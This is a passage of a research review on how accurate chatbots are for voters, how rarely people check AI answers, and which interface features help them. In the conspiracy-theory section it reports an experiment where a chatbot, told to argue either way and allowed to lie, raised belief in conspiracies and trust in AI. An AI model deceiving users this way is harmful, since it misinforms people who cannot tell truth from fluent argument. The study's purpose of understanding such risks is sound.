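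| Chatbot | Forum AI | The Institute | Just Facts: falsehoods of the right | Just Facts: falsehoods of the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 91 | 89 | 94 | 75 |
| Gemini | 75 | 84 | 91 | 76 |
| Claude | 59 | 64 | 91 | 81 |
| Grok | 57 | 66 | 73 | 84 |

Forum AI and the Institute used different questions and graders, yet both ranked ChatGPT first and Gemini second, with the other two well behind. Goldman values this kind of agreement. Claude did much better with Just Facts, which tested paid versions and worded its questions very precisely, while the Institute tested free versions. A ranking may therefore not hold for the version a particular voter uses, and companies change their models every few months.

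Statement also asked the four chatbots to comment on Forum AI's findings. ChatGPT answered that the auditors had measured how closely a chatbot resembles a professional newsroom when they should have measured how close it comes to the truth. Uscinski made roughly the same complaint about fact-checkers. In both cases, the complaint matters for disputed questions but hardly at all for a quotation from a dead congressman.

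A chatbot's description of itself is poor evidence, though. Grok's reply attributed some of its errors to a design that relies heavily on posts from the social network X. But the Institute found no links to X in Grok's 400 answers. Grok may have used posts without linking to them, or the version the Institute tested may work differently, but a user can't tell which from Grok's explanation.

### Interests and slant

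The companies that make chatbots have their own interests, which sometimes show in the answers. Meta's Muse Spark was the only model in the Institute's audit that tended to cite social media, particularly Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. Yet its answers that cited social media were wrong about as often as its other answers. Users can't simply choose a chatbot whose maker has no motive to mislead, as Goldman would advise, because large companies with business before the government run all the popular ones.

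Political slant is easier to measure. Forum AI's experts found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT tended to present facts in a way that favoured the left, while Grok tended to favour the right. Just Facts found the same division in the chatbots' errors, although only ChatGPT's gap between the two sets of questions was statistically significant. Issues & Insights cites a 2025 study by researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth in which Republicans, Democrats and independents all judged nearly every leading model to lean left.

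A slanted source can still be accurate. DeVerna and colleagues found that the news sites their models cited were popular with Democrats, but nearly 99% of them had good reliability ratings. They measured a site's politics by who shared its links on Twitter, which reflects the site's audience more than the content of its articles.

A known slant can even help a user, because a think tank is more credible when it accepts a finding it would rather reject. If Grok and Claude agree that native dropouts lost wages after the boatlift, that is stronger evidence than agreement between two chatbots that lean the same way. The Just Facts scores fit this, since Grok did worst on the falsehoods that the other three handled well. But Grok and Claude were trained on much of the same text, so they are less independent than two rival think tanks.

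#### What a warning of bias does

Politicians often warn people about chatbot bias, and the warnings themselves have effects. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that academic economists generally reject, such as the belief that immigrants gain jobs at the expense of native workers. Each person discussed one such belief over three rounds with ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to argue for the economists' view while staying truthful.

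Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

| Before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the belief (scale of 0 to 4) | Dropped the belief entirely |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 1.20 | 34% |
| Strong warning | 0.86 | 22% |

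The strong warning cut ChatGPT's influence by 28%, and a milder one by 23%. People who read the strong warning wrote more and argued more, so they hadn't simply stopped listening. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group. The warning therefore didn't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one, and on these topics it moved people away from the view that most economists hold. It also reduced ChatGPT's influence when party loyalty gave no reason to suspect the answer. Suppose a Republican supports rent control, and a chatbot that he believes favours Democrats tells him that economists think it does harm. He should give that answer more weight than usual, because the chatbot is arguing against the side he thinks it favours. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warnings still reduced ChatGPT's influence after accounting for whether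 a belief fitted the person's party.

### Track records in forecasting

The forecasting site Metaculus, which scores predictions about world events, now gives chatbots some of the track record that Goldman valued. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and had never been won by an AI. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

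Metaculus scores are logarithmic. A 20-point lead means roughly that the professionals gave a 61% chance to something that later happened, when the bots gave it 50%. A 0.26-point lead is the difference between 50.1% and 50%.

Forecasting records are the closest thing chatbots have to Goldman's eclipse prediction. A voter who knows nothing about forecasting can see which events happened and who expected them, without trusting anyone's opinion of AI. The results give her good reason to believe that the best systems can weigh mixed evidence and state sensible odds. However, developers build these systems for forecasting, and the free chatbot on her phone may do worse.

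The track record also leaves out the part of the wage question that divides economists, the effect of limiting immigration. Suppose a system predicts that dropouts will earn 2% more next year if Congress limits immigration and 1% more if it doesn't. Only one of these predictions can be tested, because Congress will either impose the limit or not. The effect of the limit is the difference between the two outcomes, and it can't be observed because only one of them will happen. Value judgements can't be tested against outcomes either.

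### What a layperson can use today

A voter can check voting rules on the state election website without first deciding whether a chatbot is reliable. The audits found enough wrong and incomplete chatbot answers to make checking worthwhile, and the chatbot can save her time by linking to the site.

A user has fairly good evidence that the leading chatbots do well on a rumour or a claim that fact-checkers have already examined, and better than a page of search results. She can take a minute to ask a second chatbot from another company, which will often disagree if the first is wrong. She should be more careful with a story that broke today, when error rates are highest and both chatbots may be relying on the same early reports.

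The evidence about chatbots doesn't extend to disputed causal claims, so for these she does better to treat the chatbot as Mark's reporter. She can ask it which economists hold each view and where they published it, then open the papers to confirm that they did. She can look up Card's and Borjas's training, critics and records, so it makes sense to ask Goldman's questions about them. She may still be unable to choose between them, but she will know that the economists themselves disagree, and that a chatbot which reports only one of them has left out the other's view.

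## How often people check chatbot answers, and whether they end up better informed

A voter can often check a chatbot's answer in a few minutes by looking up an election rule, asking a second chatbot or opening a cited paper. In surveys, most people who use AI say they check its answers at least sometimes, but records of what people type and click suggest that they check few of them.

### What people say

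*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 Americans that Google and the Ad Council Research Institute ran in May 2025. Respondents were asked in an open question whether they check generative AI results, and if so why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who always do, and 24% said they rarely or never check. Only 25% mentioned comparing the results with other sources, such as a search engine. Some were checking the grammar or tone of something AI had written for them, rather than whether a claim was true.

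About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts something they know. This will catch obvious mistakes, but someone who has never read a wage study won't be suspicious of a fluent answer about one. Others don't check because they trust AI, don't use it for anything important, or want to save time. One respondent wrote that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

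The 75% figure is probably too high, because the question came after several about AI's mistakes, which would remind people that they ought to check. The survey also covered every use of AI and didn't ask about politics.

Even if everyone reported their habits accurately, the 75% is the share of people who check answers, and the share of answers checked could be much lower. Suppose 100 people each get ten answers a week. If 13 of them check everything, 62 check one answer in ten and 25 check nothing, they check 192 of the 1,000 answers.

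### What people type

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Some came from conversations that people had posted publicly, and the rest from ChatGPT users who had agreed to share theirs. An AI model sorted the messages. In 368,644 exchanges, the user responded to an answer that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies, for example by asking for a source or saying that a deadline was wrong.

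The logs don't record whether anyone clicked a link or searched elsewhere, so a user who opened three sources and found that they supported the answer looks the same as one who accepted it without checking. Someone who read the answer and closed the chat doesn't appear in the figures. The 28.7% also includes people who only asked the chatbot whether it was sure, which rarely verifies anything. That figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many answers people check, and the true share could be higher or lower.

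Much of the doubt was concentrated in a small share of conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, Biswas and Lin found that users in the most sceptical tenth questioned or disputed at least 71% of the answers. About 14% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help were in this group, compared with 5% of those about writing. One likely reason is that a programmer can see when suggested code doesn't run, whereas a voter gets no such signal when an answer about wages is wrong. Biswas and Lin sorted conversations into seven broad topics, none of which was politics.

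They also examined whether the answers gave users sources to check. About 31.9% invoked some outside authority, with phrases such as "research suggests", but only 1.33% contained a web address. In a small audit, only two-thirds of the phrases that the software had flagged were appeals to authority, so the first figure may be nearer 21%. The second is too low, because the saved records of ChatGPT and Gemini conversations have no separate field for sources that users may have seen on screen. Still, when an answer appeals to experts without a link, users have to find the source themselves.

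### What people click

In March 2025, the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults, with their consent. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports the main results, and *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The participants made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI-written summary. The table shows what people did next.

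| Next step | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

These differences remained after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query and each person's habits. But Google may show summaries for questions that a sentence or two can settle, so the differences don't prove that summaries caused people to click less. The other 65% of visits to pages with a summary ended in a further search or a visit to a site not listed on the page, and some of those people may have been checking the summary. The data also cover every subject, including simple facts such as the boiling point of water, for which people have little reason to open a source. Even if people clicked cited sources ten times as often for political summaries as for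 the average summary, they would do so only one time in ten.

People click on references somewhat more often in chatbots, at least when they know they are in a study. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants clicked ChatGPT's references about 12% of the time, the highest rate among the chatbots tested.

In *Learning by Chatting*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) recruited 80 people to learn about nutrition for eight days and keep a diary, half of them using ChatGPT and half using Google without its AI summaries. ChatGPT users described checking something against another source in 3 of their 98 diary entries (3%), compared with 27 of 140 (19%) for Google users. Google users considered whether a source was credible in 31% of entries, while ChatGPT users never mentioned source credibility.

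Part of the gap probably comes from the tools. Someone looking at a page of search results can easily open a second result, whereas someone told by researchers to use ChatGPT may feel that they shouldn't go elsewhere. In the final test, Google users scored an average of 12.9 out of 17 and ChatGPT users 11.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 14 ChatGPT users and 21 Google users finished the study, and its subject, nutrition, is not a partisan one.

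Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension instead of diaries to record which pages 199 people opened. The participants answered six general-knowledge questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with a chatbot's answer and a web search button below it, and participants earned ten pence for each correct answer.

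Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, so checking seems to be mostly habit. People who already trusted chatbots checked less. Only 1% of the ordinary pages participants opened came from the chatbot's links. Without telling participants, the researchers had made the chatbot answer three of the six questions wrongly, chosen at random. People were no more likely to look elsewhere when it was wrong, which suggests that wrong answers did little to make them suspicious.

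People probably checked answers more often in this experiment than voters do at home, where they have no reward for accuracy and no button inviting them to search. People who agree to install tracking software may also be unusual. No study has measured how often people check chatbots' answers to political questions in particular.

### Whether people end up with truer beliefs

Someone who never checks a chatbot's answers can still learn a lot from it if it is usually right. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested this on politics in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

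In a survey of 2,499 UK adults just after the 2024 general election, about a third of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the previous month. Of these, 87% said the information was accurate, though they weren't asked how they had judged this.

They then ran trials with 2,858 people, of whom 1,147 took part in the comparison between chatbots and search. Each person rated their agreement with 16 statements, half of them true, on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements covered climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Participants then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated all the statements again. Their ratings on the other two topics showed how much their answers would have changed without the research.

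Researching the topics made people agree more with the true statements and less with the false ones, by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or search. Chatbot users spent an average of 18 minutes on the two topics, and search users spent 20. Research also moved people's own opinions towards the progressive side, by about as much with search as with chatbots.

The trial was too small to show that chatbots and search are equally good. In the researchers' statistical model, the average gain from research was 0.26 units, and the estimated advantage of chatbots over search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as no real difference. They cite the fact that the plausible range covers this whole zone as support for their conclusion, but showing that the two are equally good would require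 the range to lie inside the zone. On these figures, the difference could be anywhere from about a third of the average gain in favour of search to about half of it in favour of chatbots.

The remaining 1,711 people all used GPT-4o. For some, the researchers had told it to support whatever the person already believed, and for others to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed how much more accurate people's beliefs became. Both instructions were about which viewpoint to support, so the chatbot could follow them without stating anything false.

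The trial tested one country around one election, in short sessions, with chatbots that couldn't search the web. Current chatbots can, which should help them with recent events but also exposes them to unreliable pages. The researchers took the true statements from reports by British think tanks with differing politics, and those claims may still be open to dispute. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, still advises people to check other sources where they can.

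Search helped people more here than in Aslett's experiments, probably because reliable material is easier to find on immigration or climate change than on a false story published two days earlier.

The British trial measured what people learn when an experimenter asks them to research a topic, which few people do unprompted. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. Over eight weeks, one version quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This had little effect on users' political views, and the researchers point out that few users ever raise any given political topic. For the same reason, most people probably learn less about politics from ordinary chatbot use than participants in the British trial did.

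### Fact-checks written by chatbots

Many people ask a chatbot about one claim they have heard rather than a whole topic. In an early test of this in 2024, DeVerna and colleagues showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, some with a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5. The fact-checks didn't generally make people better at telling true headlines from false ones.

This is unsurprising given how bad the fact-checks were. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but it was unsure about 65% of the true ones and called another 20% false. If "unsure" counts as a mistake, it was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who called every headline false.

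He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested the same idea with GPT-5.1, which could search the web. They recruited 705 Americans for two experiments. Participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. One chatbot took its news from left-leaning outlets and the other from right-leaning ones, and each was instructed to reflect the politics of its sources. The chatbots correctly judged 80% to 91% of the headlines, depending on the chatbot, the experiment and whether the headline was true. The table shows the average change in trust in each experiment.

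| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96, −1.02 | +0.45, +0.27 |

People's judgements improved on average because the chatbots were usually right. But when a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. In the first experiment, any chatbot that was right about true headlines more than about half the time would have raised trust in them on average. So a chatbot can leave the public better informed even if its users don't notice its mistakes.

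Wrong verdicts on false headlines moved people about half as far or less. People may have known something about the story, or the chatbot may have argued less convincingly. The researchers didn't plant the errors, so the headlines the chatbots got wrong may differ from the rest in other ways.

The chatbots' task was also easier than it would be in ordinary use. All the false headlines came from the sites of fact-checkers, who had already examined them, and the chatbots had instructions to cite fact-checkers when possible. A claim that a politician made this morning would be harder to check, because fact-checkers may not have examined it yet.

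People moved towards a chatbot's verdict even when its politics were opposed to their own. The chatbot's politics mattered more in the second experiment, where people chose which one to use. About 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot, and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one, which was slightly less accurate.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It could raise people's belief substantially as well as lower it. People it had argued into a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative than the others did, and came away with more trust in AI.

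The experiment shows that a user's feeling of having learned something is no guide to whether the chatbot told the truth. It doesn't show that chatbots spread conspiracy theories, because no ordinary chatbot has instructions like the ones in this experiment.

### Being informed without verifying

The results of He and colleagues and of Costello and colleagues are consistent with each other if people mostly believe what a chatbot tells them. Users who do this become informed when the chatbot is accurate and misinformed when it isn't, without verifying its answers in either case.

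Suppose Ann believes everything a chatbot says about a series of true-or-false claims. Beth checks every answer and catches half of the chatbot's errors, but also wrongly rejects 5% of its correct answers. The table shows how often each of them ends up with a true belief.

| Chatbot is right | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 90% | 90.5% |
| 70% of the time | 70% | 81.5% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 72.5% |

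With the most accurate chatbot, Beth's work gains her half a percentage point, and a trial would need tens of thousands of answers to detect the difference between her and Ann. The British trial compared people before and after they used chatbots that were mostly accurate, so it shows that they learned something, but users like Ann and users like Beth would both have produced that result.

The difference matters when the chatbot becomes less accurate, for example because the company changes the model or the user switches from asking about election law to a story that broke an hour ago. Ann's beliefs then become less accurate by the same amount. Nobody warns her, and the answers are as well written as before.

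Yazan and colleagues found that many people resemble Ann. The odds that a participant answered a question correctly were nearly eight times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. Compared with participants with average general trust in chatbots, those with fairly high trust (one standard deviation above the mean) had about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, but about 0.7 times the odds when it was wrong.

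People who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate. But the researchers had picked questions on which web sources conflict, so searching might work better on a question with a clear official answer. People who consulted a second AI tool were more accurate overall, but the benefit was clear only on questions where the first chatbot had been right, so the second tool apparently reassured them about correct answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones. People who knew more about AI did better when the chatbot was wrong. They didn't check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found.

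This doesn't make Ann foolish, since her one vote gives her little reason to check. But when millions of people believe the same chatbot, they all make the same mistakes, and few of them notice.

### An experiment that would separate the two

To tell whether people verify a chatbot's answers or just absorb them, researchers would have to control both when the chatbot is wrong and whether people can check it. Yazan and colleagues controlled when the chatbot was wrong but let everyone search, so they had no group without search for comparison.

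A better experiment would give two groups the same answers to political questions, with errors planted at random. One group would see only the text, and the other would also get the links and a web browser. For each group, the researchers would subtract the share of false answers people accepted from the share of accurate answers they accepted.

Suppose people who can't check a chatbot's answers accept 90% of the accurate ones and 80% of the false ones. That ten-point gap must come from what they already knew or from something odd in the false answers. If people who can check accept 90% and 55%, the chance to check has widened the gap by 25 points, to 35. If their gap is also ten points, checking hasn't helped them tell accurate answers from false ones, however much they learned from the accurate answers.

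The planted errors should be rare, perhaps one answer in ten. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and one participant concluded that chatbots "were mostly wrong". Someone who believes that will be more suspicious than a normal user. At one error in ten, 1,000 people who each saw 20 answers would see 2,000 errors in total, enough to measure how often people accept a false answer to within about three percentage points.

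The errors should also vary in kind. A wrong figure for the number of foreign-born workers would test whether people open the official table. A real study cited for the opposite of what it found would test whether they read past the title. A claim that economists agree about the wage effects of the Mariel boatlift would test whether they notice that one side is missing, which is probably the hardest of the three. The test would have to exclude questions of value, because they have no accurate answer to compare with.

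Researchers shouldn't remind participants to check the answers, since voters at home don't get a reminder. The experiment by Velez and colleagues shows that a custom chatbot can be studied in everyday use for weeks, but people so rarely raise a given political subject that researchers would have to supply most of the questions. They would also have to tell participants afterwards which answers were false. That should undo most of the harm, since Costello and colleagues found that corrections reversed the effect of a misleading chatbot.

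Half of the errors should favour the left and half the right. A Democrat who rejects only the errors that help Republicans may be relying on her politics rather than evidence. To find out, researchers can check whether she also rejects accurate answers that help Republicans.

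## Which interface features help people check

People who accept most answers without checking might still check one if it took only a second or if something on the screen made them doubt it. Designers have tried to encourage checking with links, quoted passages, confidence scores, highlighting and warnings. A feature improves appropriate reliance only if it makes people reject more wrong answers without making them reject about as many more right ones. Many features only raise or lower people's trust in all answers, right or wrong.

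### Links to sources

A link gives users something to compare the answer with, but few use it. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania had 12 undergraduates use nine chatbots and judge whether the answers were accurate. The students paid most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about half as often. With 12 students, the figure for any one chatbot is rough, but they hovered more than they clicked throughout, probably because hovering is quick and keeps the answer on the screen.

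Links affect people even when they don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in its replies from 1 to 10. The replies had zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers that revealed a web address when the user pointed at them. For some participants, the researchers replaced these addresses with ones from other people's questions, so a reply about taxes might cite a page about the moon.

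People trusted replies with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones but, according to the researchers, still more than none. Participants pointed at a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 replies that had any, fewer than one in ten. When the citation they pointed at had a random address, they rated the reply 7.55 on average, about the same as replies without citations (7.73). Random citations therefore seem to stop increasing trust once people look at them.

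*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether links change people's answers. In the study, 308 Americans answered eight questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some replies included an explanation, three links, or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the chatbot.

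| Reply | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With links | 73% | 68% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

Links made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, while explanations made them agree more with both.

Participants opened a link in about a quarter of the replies that included links, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Most people who opened a link still answered incorrectly, even though the linked pages were real and mostly accurate and so often contradicted the chatbot. A real chatbot may have taken its mistake from the page it links to, in which case opening the page would only confirm the mistake.

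### How often the cited page supports the sentence

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared Google's AI-written summaries with the pages they cited, using 55,393 trending searches run in March and April 2026. Of 98,020 claims, the cited pages conflicted with 4.1% and did not address another 7.0%. The pages may in fact address some of that 7%, because the researchers' software may not have retrieved all their text. About one search in seven produced a summary, so the average summary contained roughly 13 claims, of which one or two lacked support.

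Xu and colleagues also found that the quality of a source had little to do with whether it supported the claim. A user who sees a respected name on a link without opening it learns something about the publisher, but not whether the page supports the claim. Google showed fewer summaries for politically sensitive searches, so these figures come mostly from other subjects.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's summaries on medical questions, used software to compare 12,175 statements with the pages attached to them and found support for only 47%. A further 4,996 factual statements had no citation. The gap between 89% and 47% is partly due to different ways of counting. Xu and colleagues split sentences into single claims, while the medical audit scored whole statements. If a sentence makes four claims and each has an 89% chance of support, the chance that all four have it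 is 0.89⁴, or 63%. Different subjects and software may account for the rest.

Audits of chatbots disagree almost as much. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined several AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which browse many pages before writing a report. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems, though an AI model judged the citations and agreed only moderately with human raters. Some systems also listed links not attached to any sentence, which makes an answer look better supported than it is. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Even at 94%, an answer with ten citations has a 46% chance of containing at least one inaccurate one.

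The cited page may also be AI-generated. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on what AI search tools cite, reports that Allaham and Diakopoulos ran a detector on 19,154 cited pages, and it labelled about 16% as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but if the true share is close to that, some links lead to text by a similar model, which may repeat the chatbot's error and so gives little independent support for its answer.

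### Which political sources the links lead to

The obvious place to check a party's position is the party's own website. In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki, Noguchi and their colleagues (2026) asked three chatbot models with web search about the policies of five American and eight Japanese parties, and sorted the sources the models cited. The table shows the share of citations that led to the party's own site for the American questions.

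| Model | Republican Party | Four other parties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.3% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 19.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.9% | 21.3% |

The researchers suspect that the much larger amount of online material about a governing party crowds out the party's own pages. They grouped the Democrats with the Greens, the Libertarians and the Constitution Party, which get far less press, so the table doesn't show how the two main parties compare.

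The models cited different kinds of sources. Most of Claude's American citations (59%) went to news organisations and other companies. About 13% of Gemini's went to sites where anyone can publish, which GPT-5 almost never cited, and 12% went to the sites of rival parties. The mix of sources barely changed when the researchers told the models that the user was a well-informed progressive, a well-informed conservative or a neutral person who knew little.

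A voter who follows a link to a party's platform can verify what the party promises, because the party is the authority on its own promises. The platform won't help her judge whether the policy would work. If the link leads to a rival party's site, she should look for the original platform.

### Confidence displays

A confidence display should tell users which answers need checking. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Meta, studied these displays in *When Should I Trust This?* using interviews, a survey and a large experiment. They first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI every day or every week. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they didn't agree on what "confident" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that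 came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings within one interview. One thought a confident chatbot had done the checking for her: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

Suppose a chatbot labeled its answer about immigration and average wages "85% confident". A voter might take the label to mean that the answer is probably right, that 85% of economists agree with it, or that it closely follows the academic review. A voter who thinks the label means the chatbot has already verified the answer will probably not check it.

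The researchers then surveyed 1,000 American adults who use chatbots at least once a month. Almost 95% said they check answers sometimes but not always, mostly by searching online or reading the chatbot's sources. Few asked the chatbot how confident it was. Most thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health (79%), law (77%) or financial planning (72%). Voting information ranked between these and everyday needs such as recipes (59%).

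In the experiment, 5,151 American adults each studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The topics were not political. The user had asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or what dose of a blood-pressure drug doctors recommend, and the reply was either right or wrong. Some replies had no indicator. The others had one of the following:

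- a label showing high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage (85% or 30%)
- icons of the sources
- source icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed

Participants rated the reply, learned whether it was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

The confidence indicators had small effects. On a five-point accuracy scale, participants rated replies marked high-confidence 3.77 on average and those marked low-confidence 3.62. Replies that were right also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. So people could hardly tell right replies from wrong ones, and the markings affected their ratings about as much as actual accuracy did. The researchers had assigned the markings regardless of whether the reply was right. If a company's markings were always correct, the two effects together would still separate right replies from wrong ones by only about 0.3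 points.

Once people learned whether the reply was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust in the chatbot or their impression of it. This isn't strong evidence against indicators, because people who know the answer don't need a hint. Trust did fall further, on average, among people who had seen a high-confidence marking (0.57 points) than among those who had seen a low-confidence one (0.41 points). The design was also far from real use, because participants saw a single screenshot, couldn't open a source and had no decision to make.

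Confidence scores seem to matter more when people have to act on them. In the earlier experiment with fact-checkers' claims, Warren and colleagues showed a certainty score next to each AI verdict. Participants used the verdict 63% of the time when the score was above 50% and 47% when it was below, although the system was equally accurate at both levels. One verdict, on a claim about windmills, was "False" with 31% certainty. If that score were the chance that the verdict was right, the claim would probably be true.

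A confidence score helps if answers marked 85% are right about 85% of the time. Developers can test this for registration deadlines, because they can look up the correct dates. For the effect of immigration on wages, they have no agreed answer to compare with, so a percentage would look just as precise but mean much less.

### Evidence shown in place

An interface can show people evidence they wouldn't look up themselves. Seven of the nine chatbots Ouyang and Narechania examined could show a preview when the user hovered over a reference. Most of the people Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed preferred panels that open inside the chat to pop-ups, and they liked seeing the excerpt behind a claim. Placement seems to matter. When Warren and colleagues put documents one click away on the same page, most participants opened all of them, whereas most of Kim's participants never opened a link.

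*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports controlled tests of citations for claims about data. Clicking a citation opened a floating window that showed the steps of the analysis. People who had these citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who saw no explanation did. For incorrect claims, the window also worked better than showing the computer code, probably because it was easier to read. Most political evidence, however, can't be followed step by step to the end the way a calculation can.

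In Si and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia claims, showing people the source passages along with ChatGPT's explanation made no difference to how often they judged claims correctly when ChatGPT was right. When it was wrong, people who also saw the passages judged correctly somewhat more often, but this could be chance, because each group had about 16 people and few explanations were wrong.

Warren and colleagues' participants all saw the evidence, and they relied on 73% of the AI system's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. The study had no comparison group, so it's unclear how much of that gap came from the evidence. The researchers had removed the publishers' names so that people's opinions of them wouldn't affect the results. Participants complained that they couldn't fully trust anonymous passages, and some judged them by their style or treated statistics as a sign of quality.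 Statistics would be a poor test of a political source, since think tanks on both sides of the immigration debate publish them. Interfaces should therefore show the publisher's name with each passage, which also lets users do some second-order checking.

A genuine quotation can still mislead by what it leaves out. A chatbot could quote Borjas's finding that dropouts' wages fell sharply and omit his finding that they had recovered by 1990. Software can confirm that the words appear on the page, but only someone who reads the surrounding text will notice the omission. Displaying the surrounding paragraphs would help, though reading them would take users longer.

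### Highlighting and warnings

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three designs meant to stop people accepting advice too readily. They had 400 people answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Each person then saw advice from GPT-4o, selected so that about half of it was bad, and answered again.

One group saw only the advice, and a second also saw a reminder to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words with high model uncertainty. The last group read the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the answer themselves.

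The highlighting was based on the probability that a language model assigns to each word as it writes. Words below about 37% appeared in red and those between 37% and 61% in pink. A low probability may reflect uncertainty about a fact, but it can also mean that there were several good ways to phrase something. In an answer about wages, a model might split the probability between "slight" and "small", then assign a high probability to a wrong figure because it appears on so many websites.

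The analysis covered cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice. On the logic questions, highlighting raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 44% to 62%. It also lowered the share of right advice that they followed from 66% to 52%, though this drop could be chance. If both changes are real, highlighting helps by 18 points when the advice is wrong and hurts by 14 when it is right, so it helps overall only if the advice is wrong more than 14/(14 + 18), or about 44%, of the time. Current chatbots are wrong much less often than that on most questions. Even this calculation favours highlighting, because someone who rejects wrong advice may be keeping a wrong answer of their own.

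The plain reminder did best on the logic questions. People who saw it rejected 56% of the wrong advice and followed 71% of the right advice, and they took only slightly longer. But it didn't improve appropriate reliance on the bean-estimation task, and none of the designs made people's final answers significantly more accurate on either task.

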